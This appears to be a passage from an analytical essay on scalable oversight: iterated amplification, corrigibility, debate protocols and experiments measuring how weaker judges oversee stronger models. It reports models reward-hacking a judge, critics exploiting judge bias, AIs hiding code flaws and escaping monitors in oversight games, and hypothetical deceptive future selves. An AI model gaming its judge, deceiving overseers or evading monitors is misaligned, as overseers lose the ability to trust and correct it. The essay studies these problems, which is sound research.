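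If the procedure works, it answers the argument for collapse at premise 5, the step from a better-informed overseer to indirect normativity. Hugh becomes better informed by asking questions and reading the answers, so nobody has to define what a better-informed Hugh would say. The developer still has to choose how many assistants Hugh gets and how long he thinks, but can test and change these choices. Arthur still acts mostly on predictions, since Hugh reviews only a small share of its actions, but those reviews provide real examples of the judgment it has to predict.

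This answer depends on what the developer asks Arthur to predict. Christiano distinguishes between a system that learns from a person who is consulting it and one that directly predicts what HCH would say. He expects the first to make worse predictions but to be easier to build. The second may be more capable, but nobody can ever run HCH to check its predictions. A developer who chooses it is therefore relying on a hypothetical overseer again, and premise 5 applies.

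## Does repeated assistance lead to the same place as idealized reflection?

A developer who trains Arthur only on an amplified Hugh's ratings never has to say what an idealized Hugh would want. In 2014 Christiano expected repeated rounds of this training to converge "to the desired limit", provided that simple overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognize appropriate improvements. If he was right, amplification gradually reaches the same endpoint as idealized reflection. The developer has avoided indirect normativity even if he was wrong, but doesn't know where the process will end.

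### Approving and recognizing a better overseer

Hugh may be too reluctant or too willing to approve a new overseer. One commenter on Christiano's proposal wanted the AI to carry a large warning against ever changing its overseer, because a manipulator might persuade Hugh to make them the new one. The commenter thought this was far more likely than a manipulator being able to influence every one of Hugh's decisions. But if Hugh heeds the warning, Arthur will permanently stay near Hugh's level.

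Hugh can easily recognize an improvement in chemistry, because he can wait and see whether the new overseer's catalysts work. He will find it harder when the new overseer has ideas that he lacks. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have aligned humans to their own purposes. These humans build bridges and defend the colony well, but they never investigate the world scientifically, because the ants have no concept of science. The ants could not recognize a scientist as an improvement.

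*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Christiano's argument that imperfect stages would correct each other. He reasoned that an agent with a distorted version of Hugh's preferences will normally build successors that share the distortion. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share Hugh's actual preferences, even if its own copy of them is slightly wrong, so the distortion should shrink.

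Let d<sub>n</sub> be the distortion after n rounds. Suppose each round keeps a fraction r of the old distortion and adds a new error e:

d<sub>n+1</sub> = r d<sub>n</sub> + e

If e is 1 point and nothing gets corrected (r = 1), the distortion reaches 16 points after 16 rounds. If each round removes half of the old distortion (r = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2 points. If each round makes the old distortion 10% worse (r = 1.1), the total reaches about 36 points after 16 rounds. The distortion therefore converges only if r is below 1.

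*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes what would have to keep r low. The "basin" is an abstract picture in which engineers test a design and find, understand and fix its problems, while the AI doesn't interfere. Another researcher, who had relied on this picture in an earlier proposal, came to expect that the engineers would stop noticing flaws long before the agent was robustly corrigible. The equation also measures distortion against Hugh's preferences at the time, so if those preferences change, the agents will faithfully follow the change.

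### Two acceptable sequences of upgrades

Suppose Hugh cares equally about the factory workers' comfort and their independence. He accepts a new overseer if it knows more than he does and the weights it gives to comfort and independence are within 5 percentage points of his. Each accepted overseer then chooses the next one by the same test.

In one sequence, the first assistants are engineers who show Hugh how much exhausting work the machines could take over. He comes to give comfort a weight of 55%, which makes the next engineer's case more persuasive to him. In the other sequence, the first assistants are historians who explain what happened to workers who lost control of their jobs, and Hugh comes to give more weight to independence. After eight upgrades, Arthur proposes a system that would make most of the workers' decisions for them, raising comfort by 10 and lowering independence by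 8.

| Overseer | Weight on comfort | Weight on independence | Rating of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh today | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Eight upgrades, engineers first | 90% | 10% | 8.2 |
| Eight upgrades, historians first | 10% | 90% | −6.2 |

Every overseer in both sequences approved of the next one and had good evidence that it was better informed. Hugh could require every overseer's weights to stay within 20 points of his original weights. The two sequences would then stop at ratings of 4.6 and −2.6, which still have opposite signs, and the limit would also block any larger change he had good reason to want.

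Idealized reflection has the same problem because its result can depend on the order in which Hugh hears the arguments. So there may be no single "desired limit" for amplification to reach. Hugh's advantage is that he can try both orders for a while, see that they lead to different conclusions, and ask the engineers and the historians to answer each other before he goes on.

### Can short thoughts add up to a long one?

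In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a critique of amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky doubted that many people who each think for a day could together understand something that none of them understands alone. He imagined copies of a bright agent who knows only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by evening. He doubted that they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires a grasp of calculus. They could follow the instructions of a program capable of inventing it, but then they would not understand what the program was doing. He argued that if good people each operate one small part of a computer, their goodness does not carry over to the computer's output.

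Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. He argued more narrowly that systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak agents that do none of this optimization, then repeatedly combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

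Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo. He described a network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the first one's state after 100 steps, runs it for another 200, and so on. Unlike AlphaGo, this network has no outside standard to correct whatever judgments it converges on, which may be bad. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification could only work if the thing being amplified would become very smart just by continuing for long enough.

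Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. Anyone who distrusts where a person would end up after unlimited thought therefore has the same reason to distrust the limit of amplification. Christiano said he expects people, even those with little time each, to converge on good enough answers eventually.

Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with long reflection by the right person. He believed a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things. He objected that each person in the scheme gets only a day, because training needs so many examples.

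### Do small errors compound?

Yudkowsky was attracted to the scheme by the idea of exact imitation. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. The developer can easily check that the program solves them, but not that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out radio signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy human programmer wouldn't add hidden behavior like this. But Yudkowsky thought copying a person perfectly was harder than outperforming one. A human is smarter than a pocket calculator, for example, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy people perfectly would therefore already be dangerously capable.

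The guarantee then depends on what kind of error an imperfect copy makes. A copy that behaves exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points would be nearly as trustworthy as he is, but one that merely passes for him in conversation could differ from him in any way that people can't detect. The second round also copies a team of copies, so errors that did little harm in one copy must also do little harm in the team and in the copy of the team.

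Christiano also expected imperfect imitation, with copies that would "mess up all over the place". He wanted their mistakes to make them less competent but not less trustworthy. His plan for this relied on a smarter overseer with insight into the weaker agent's thinking, and on methods for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

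An earlier idea was to train a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and to check reality wherever they disagreed. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold one almost certainly would be. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about this idea and more hopeful about verifying and inspecting the agents. The answer to compounding errors therefore depends on the overseer learning what the agent knows, which is still unsolved.

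### Copies that stop learning

A person who reflects for twenty years changes a good deal. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* uses "continual learning" to mean a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model, for example, does not retain what someone explained to it in an earlier conversation.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that training an AI to imitate a learner won't give it this ability. Byrnes imagines a neural network learning to play the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, while a second network learns to predict its moves. The developer then freezes the second network. To keep imitating the first, it would have to reproduce with fixed connections what the first achieves by changing its connections millions of times. A computer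 with unlimited processing power could do this by finding and running the learning algorithm, but Byrnes doesn't think a practical network can.

The same goes for people. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe today or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics covered in its training data. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of study itself in a way that would also let it imitate Joe spending years building a field that nobody has written about.

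A commenter objected that a model can write notes to itself. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the model linear algebra textbooks to read. Each time the model produces a word, it looks at the books and its notes afresh and has only a limited number of steps to make sense of them. Understanding eigenvectors requires already understanding matrices, so Byrnes predicts that the notes will be as baffling to the model as the books. The commenter replied that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to look for another explanation when one fails. Neither could point to an experiment that settles the disagreement.

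If Byrnes is right, a tree of frozen Hughs falls short of one Hugh who keeps learning, and the two procedures lead to different places. But each round of distillation in amplification changes the agent's connections, so the agent doesn't stay frozen. Byrnes allows that such a loop of data collection and retraining might work, but says the learning would then come from the loop and not from imitation. In that case, the agent's imitation of a trustworthy person would not be a reason to trust the part of the process in which it learns something new.

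*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* relies on this argument to claim that such systems would be too weak to matter much. One commenter there pointed out that a language model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had solved an open problem from the FrontierMath benchmark, and suspected that the case against amplification proved too much. The commenter thought these systems might well become superintelligent instead, but not stay aligned.

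### Can the supervisor keep up with the planner?

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, raised a related worry with Christiano in a December 2022 discussion. Suppose Hugh and a supervising AI can judge a plan's effects up to a day ahead, and a planning AI learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something harmful over that longer period, and Hugh and the supervisor approve it.

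Christiano asked how the planner had learned to look years ahead without first trying out plans that long. He expected that whatever made this possible would help the supervisor too. In the simple design he described, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of one network and learn from the same data. If the planner uses a calculator, both get the result. Hugh, with the supervisor's help, scores the planner on the consequences of its plans and the supervisor on the accuracy of its answers. Christiano wants those answers to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs. He argued that the supervisor can always report those beliefs during training, so training will make it do something else only if that scores better.

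This is a good answer to the claim that planners must exceed their supervisors. But whenever Hugh is wrong, a supervisor that tells him what he expects to hear scores better than one that tells him the truth, as the human simulator does in the example of the vault and the diamond.

Alfour then argued that when a planner takes notes, uses tools and builds other systems, it becomes part of something larger, and its own beliefs matter less and less. Christiano called this "buck-passing", because saying that an AI is hard to align only because it will build another AI that is hard to align doesn't explain where the difficulty lies. Hugh also rates the planner on how its plans affect later systems. But Christiano agreed that a network with something as simple as pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the network, and that such a system could deliberately disempower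 everyone without representing this anywhere internally. That is close to Yudkowsky's worry about people who operate a computer they don't understand.

Christiano's reply works like a proof by induction, in which each trustworthy system produces another. In practice, each round can also fail. If each of 16 rounds has a 1% chance of producing an untrustworthy agent, and later rounds can't repair the damage, the process fails about 15% of the time. If it continued forever at that rate, it would be certain to fail. If the chance of failure halves with each round, because better assistants make better inspectors, the total stays below 2% however many rounds there are. The chance per round could also rise, because later agents are better at hiding things. The process can reach a limit safely only if this chance shrinks fast enough, and nobody has measured it.

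### Corruption along the way

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. Dai lists five ways this could go well:

1. People answer the questions first and program the answers into AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
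3. AI learns to do philosophy from people or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technology for a long period of reflection, perhaps thousands or millions of years.
5. Corrigible AIs protect their users until enough of them have worked out the answers.

Amplification is mostly a mixture of the third and the fifth. Dai thought something was likely to go wrong in all five, given that human minds are unreliable and developers compete with each other.

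One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Another, William_S, asked whether a pretty good future really needs so much philosophy. William_S ended up persuaded that more work on philosophy was worthwhile, but not that people were doomed without it. Rohin Shah was most hopeful about the fifth way. He said that overseers who care about getting philosophy right will think about how their values might drift, and that a corrigible AI that knows this will take care not to corrupt them.

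Dai answered that trying to be careful isn't enough if nobody knows how. In a fast-moving world, Arthur may have to ask Hugh about many unfamiliar things, and the questions might change Hugh for the worse. Shah replied that such questions would be just as corrupting if Hugh thought of them himself, and that Arthur could hold back the risky ones until the two of them had a theory of corruption. Holding them back seems sensible when there is time to wait, but it requires Arthur to know which questions are risky before anyone has the theory.

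Dai's own suggestions were to find out what separates good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or to combine ordinary oversight with idealized humans who could undo the corruption later. The second suggestion is awkward for anyone who hopes amplification makes idealization unnecessary. If Hugh's values go wrong in round three, every later round builds on the corrupted Hugh, but a definition based on Hugh before round one would still describe the uncorrupted person. Shah thought people and their AIs could switch to such a definition later if it proved useful, but Dai warned that a late switch would probably not reverse the earlier corruption.

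Philosophy is especially vulnerable to error because, as Dai observed in the same exchange, it has nothing comparable to the experiments that keep technology on track. Shah agreed, but thought AIs might acquire philosophical ability in much the way humans did. Dai couldn't rule that out but considered it risky to rely on, since people who don't understand philosophical reasoning couldn't tell whether the AI was helping them or leading them astray.

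Training could even make the assistants worse philosophers. In a later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a competent philosopher should currently be unsure what values are, and therefore unsure that serving humans is always right. Training that punishes this doubt may teach an AI to hide it, or to adopt whatever ethical theory removes it. Hugh would then get biased advice on the questions he most needs help with. A commenter suggested having one system do philosophy without acting on it while others follow instructions. This might reduce the pressure, but someone would still have to score the first system's philosophy.

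### A procedure people run and one they imagine

Amplification and idealized reflection share a good many dangers. They differ in what people can do about them.

| | Reflection that people carry out | Reflection that someone defines |
|---|---|---|
| Can people check it? | Partly. They can question Hugh and repeat a round with different assistants | Only by comparing predictions with short periods of real reflection |
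| Can people stop it? | Yes, between rounds, while they still control the AI | They can only stop the agent that acts on the prediction |
| Can people correct it? | Yes, if somebody still recognizes the mistake | They can change the definition, if the agent lets them |
| Where does its authority come from? | Consent, and accuracy for actions Hugh doesn't review | Accuracy alone |

Hugh may eventually lose the right to stop. An essay published by Forethought argues that people should aim for a future in which AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Those AIs might roughly mirror human values, or they might philosophize carefully for themselves. After either kind of handoff, Hugh may have no later round in which to change his mind.

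Under repeated assistance, Hugh agrees to each upgrade, which gives the process a kind of authority that no prediction of his views has. But if his values went wrong in round three, he will still sincerely consent to round four, and the factory's workers may never have agreed to anything. A perfect forecast of what Hugh would say after a thousand years of reflection gives him a reason to listen, but he never agreed to let that future self decide.

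"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", by Christiano and colleagues, sketches a procedure between repeated assistance and idealized reflection. Each person leaves the hard questions to a future self, who lives in a world that the AI keeps safe and may leave them to a still later self. The AI predicts where this chain would lead. Christiano explained in the comments that he wanted the predicted people to be as much like real people as possible, ideally unable to tell that they were part of a prediction. This was meant to improve on his 2012 formalization, which imagined a person alone with an unlimited computer.

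He also described a way it could fail. A future self may discover that something in the past went badly wrong, but say that all is well, because admitting the mistake would lead the AI to choose a different future in which that self would never exist. People reflecting in the real world don't face this temptation, since reporting an old mistake doesn't erase them.

### In the limit and at a finite stage

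Suppose the rounds go on forever and converge, and no round corrupts Hugh beyond repair. If Hugh rates actions by all their consequences, Arthur then has the same target as an ambitious value learner that took its values from this Hugh. That target may be one of several that idealized reflection could have produced. After any finite number of rounds, Arthur's target differs from the value learner's, because Hugh's rating contains only what he and his present assistants have worked out.

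The difficulties arise before the limit. In every round, the developer has to choose which assistants Hugh hears first and watch for changes in his motives. These are small versions of the choices that go into defining an idealized overseer. People can revise them between rounds, but over enough rounds they determine the outcome as surely as a definition would. Their size also depends on what Arthur is deciding. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple cases, a strongly corrigible AI has to work out what humans value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. One decision to build a powerful successor could therefore raise most of the difficulties in a single early round.

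Arthur's behavior depends on which version of Hugh it predicts. In the limit, Hugh has nothing left to learn and Arthur has no reason to consult him, so Arthur can act alone, as an ambitious value learner would. At a finite stage, Arthur still has reason to consult Hugh, and it shuts down when the real Hugh wants it to, as long as it acts on the ratings he would give in the present round. If Arthur can forecast Hugh's ratings in later rounds, it could act on those instead and behave as if it had already reached the limit. To prevent this, the developer has to keep Arthur answerable to the present Hugh even when Arthur can predict a wiser, later Hugh.

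## How well do assisted judges do on work beyond their own ability?

A developer who keeps Arthur answerable to the present Hugh depends on how well Hugh judges with the help he has now. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving a weaker judge help with work it couldn't do alone, then comparing its verdicts with known answers.

### The standard to meet

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues call this kind of help "amplified oversight." They want a person's feedback on a superhuman AI's output to be as good as it would be if the person understood all of the AI's reasons for that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

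Understanding the AI's reasons is close to Christiano's standard of knowing everything the AI knows. Unlimited reflection is a stronger condition, which describes an idealized overseer. But DeepMind uses this overseer only as a standard for judging the real Hugh's verdicts, so the problem of defining the idealized overseer returns only when someone checks how close Hugh's verdicts came to that standard. A researcher can check this for a math problem by looking up the right answer, which unlimited reflection would presumably reach, but has no answer to look up for a plan that changes what people want from their lives.

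Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to check one, but if a second AI looks for flaws and points to a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether those lines defeat the contract's purpose.

They also expect some difficulties. A person may defer to a persuasive assistant, the AI may have acted on statistical patterns that nobody can put into words, and people may be biased even about simple questions. A developer could try to model the bias and correct for it, but this is risky because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, a developer can't tell from Hugh's behavior alone which of his judgments are mistakes.

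### What a debate can decide

The second AI in the contract example is one of the two debaters in a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one convinces the judge.

Chess shows why debate might help a weak judge. Suppose someone wants to know whether White can force a win within the next 40 moves, counting both sides. With 30 legal moves a turn, there are about 10<sup>59</sup> ways to play them. But a spectator who knows that both players are perfect can find out by watching one game. Similarly, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with little time can decide any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

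The judge doesn't even have to read the whole debate. In a method that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Debate is efficient with your time*, one AI, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a long calculation. Her opponent, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s steps, the judge has to read at most

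log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3

bits of information. That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. In the tree of 781 Hughs, this would be like following a single path from top to bottom and ignoring everyone else.

The result assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the wrong step if there is one. A real debater in Bob's place might know that Alice is wrong without knowing which step is wrong.

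### Flaws that nobody can find

This failure is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks a range to dispute, Alice divides it into ten again, and so on. Both of them know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. If Bob has to guess for six rounds, his chance of ending up at a particular factor is one in a million, so Alice nearly always wins with her false claim.

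Something similar happened unplanned in earlier debate experiments, and it could also happen in the factory. Arthur might defend a maintenance schedule by listing a thousand parts and saying that each will last, while a critic is sure that some part will fail but can't say which.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks her claim into parts and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns the difference between the truth and his estimate. Otherwise, she loses that amount.

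Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that each part is 90% likely to be true, and that the argument as a whole is certainly wrong. If Alice picks a part and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She does no better by saying that it's too high. Bob has rejected the false argument without locating the mistake.

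Now suppose that all ten parts are true and Bob gives the same numbers. He has wrongly rejected the whole argument, but Alice earns only 0.1 for correcting him on any one part. The proof that an honest Alice wins therefore needs a condition called stability, which limits how much small errors about the parts can change the overall verdict. If errors of size ε can change the verdict with probability at most ρε, a low ρ means a stable argument. The ten-part argument has a ρ of 10, since an error of 10% in each part can overturn it. A claim that most studies support a drug is more stable. If two thirds of the studies favor the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4.

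The protocol can raise the rewards in later rounds to compensate for a higher ρ, but training then takes longer. With three rounds, it needs about 64 (4<sup>3</sup>) debates to get a useful signal for the drug claim and about 1,000 (10<sup>3</sup>) for the ten-part argument.

Under these rules, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can answer every question in it. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her from doing well on average, using not much more computation than she does. The second result doesn't need stability, so when an argument is unstable, the method errs by rejecting it. This is safer than accepting a bad argument, but Hugh would lose good plans that depend on a long chain of reasoning, along with some of the competitiveness that assistance was supposed to restore.

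The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem, but the proof has other limits. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, though the procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on Bob's work also grows about eightfold with each extra part in Alice's argument. The guarantee holds only on average, so Bob can still occasionally give a wrong verdict, which matters if he approves something catastrophic.

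For an approval-directed agent, the most important assumption is that a person can answer the smallest questions correctly. The debate then extends those answers to larger questions. If Hugh would change his answers to small questions about fairness or independence after a year's thought, even a perfect debate extends the answers he gives today.

### Judges who get help

In the early experiments, the judge often had to answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate could help because the debaters quoted the passages the judge needed. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the benefit mostly shrank or disappeared. Researchers have since focused on judges who have the information but lack ability.

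*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the experiment closest to training Arthur on an assisted Hugh's ratings. The researchers trained a version of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition math problems without giving it the correct answers. Its reward came from a judge, the smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, it also read a critique from a second copy of the model in training, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

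At its best, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6% of new problems. With a critic it reached 74.7%, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap, though that was only 2 percentage points. The difference grew as training went on, because the model without a critic learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, whereas the model with a critic stayed near its peak accuracy. This matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

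The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored long ones. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they note that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle flaw. They think critics trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

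Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that assistance doesn't always help. They had weaker models judge whether stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles were correct. In the baseline, the stronger model gave an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how much the critic changed the judge's score. The score, from 0 to 100, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

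| Task | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gap | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

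The critic helped with both the smallest gap and the largest, so the size of the gap doesn't explain the results. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of trusting them. Neither condition held in the two pairings that didn't benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this one makes sense, because Hugh can't get help from a critic who knows no more than he does about corrosion, or from an expert whose calculations he never checks.

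Where the critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. For Hugh, that would mean approving fewer bad plans like the maintenance schedule without rejecting more good ones like the catalyst.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments by human non-experts on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between AIs, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the subject.

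When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one copy argued for a statement the researchers had assigned to it, true or false, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. People who read the debates were therefore still wrong more than 40% of the time, on a task where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Combining several people's choices, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. People who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the judgments. A developer could have Hugh decide only when he feels sure, but that would leave most questions open.

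Among AI judges on the same material, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall might be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This is a reason to be wary of assisting Hugh with many copies of the same AI or of himself.

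All of this work is still experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### As the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens as the gap in ability between an AI and its weaker overseer grows. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to deceive or evade the other. In one, an AI hides a malicious flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. In another, an AI in a simulated company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. The other two are debate and Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer.

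The researchers measured general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%. The researchers used the game results to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseer was 400 points below the system it oversaw.

| Game | Estimated success of the overseer |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
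| Hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge is barely better than chance. Debate's win rate looks much higher than the other games' because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

These estimates already allow for bootstrapping through AIs of intermediate ability. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If two checks each work 70% of the time, both work only 49% of the time, so splitting a gap in two helps only if a single check across the whole gap would work less than 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help most in games that favor the overseer. Even with the best number of steps, success generally fell as the gap grew.

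The figures are rough estimates from straight lines fitted to the results of models that are now old. The games were simple, and the AIs misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Which side benefited more from greater ability also varied by game. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. When the task was to hide flaws in programs, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because more capable attackers wrote more flaws that worked, not because they hid them better.

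The later experiments also suggest the gap matters less than how the judge gets help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate offset this. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AIs cooperate to work through their disagreement. The cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3% worse with stronger ones, possibly because weak judges can't follow a sophisticated argument between opponents. If so, the best kind of assistance for Hugh may change as Arthur improves.

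Nobody can yet test the gap in ability that the argument for collapse is about. Experiments imitate it by hiding information from the judge or by using a weak language model as the judge, and Shah and colleagues point out that both methods distort it. Hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while a weak model may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The experiments give good evidence that a critic can help a judge with work somewhat beyond the judge's ability, but little reason to expect the same when Arthur is as far beyond Hugh as Hugh is beyond a child.

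### A proof that nobody had read

People have already accepted one result far beyond what anyone could follow. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. There was no paper to read, and Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. At five seconds a line, just looking at the code would take a person about 12 years of full-time work.

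The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The library's formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

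In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks, including one with an independently written program that went through nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error. He also began a guide for human readers. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, so mathematicians knew that the theorem was true well before they could explain why.

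If Arthur had proposed the proof, Hugh could have approved it safely. He would have needed to understand the statement, which is short, and to trust the checkers, which are far simpler than the proof. He wouldn't have needed a thousand years of reflection, an honest critic or any idea of how Arthur found the proof. For claims like this, an overseer's approval can be accurate no matter how much more capable the agent is, so the argument for collapse fails at its second premise.

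The method works because someone could write down exactly what would count as success. Experts had carefully vetted the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis because no checking program could do that for them, and a perfect proof of the wrong theorem would have been useless.

Arthur could also prove claims about parts of the factory's plans, such as that the boiler pipes will last ten years if the steel corrodes at no more than 0.2 mm a year. Hugh can trust the proof without reading it, but he still has to find out how fast the steel corrodes and whether the model left out something important, such as dirty water. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the work this way, with Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

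Neither settles how much the results matter. Take the system that would make most of the workers' decisions for them, which raises their comfort by 10 and lowers their independence by 8. If Hugh gives comfort a weight of w and independence the rest, he rates it

10w − 8(1 − w)

which is positive when w is above 8/18, or about 44%. Suppose Arthur could prove beyond doubt that the figures of 10 and 8 are right. Hugh would still have to choose w. Arthur could prove that the system is best according to some formula for human welfare, but somebody would first have to write the formula and show that it is the right one. That is the problem of specifying values which approval direction was meant to avoid.

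### Verdicts without an answer key

In every experiment described here, the researchers knew the correct answer, whether that was the solution to a math problem, whether a program worked or which statement about supersonic aircraft was true. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments among the tasks that most need methods like debate, but they used mathematics because they could measure the results. Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that their findings extend to work that is harder to check.

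None of these experiments tests whether assisted judges reach the views about values that they would reach after much more reflection, and apparently no other experiment has either. Success on factual questions is weak evidence that judges do. Debate moved Carro's participants 16 points toward the truth, and the researchers could call this a correction because they knew which statements were true. If a debate about comfort and independence moved the same number of people, the researchers couldn't tell from the result whether it had informed them or merely persuaded them.

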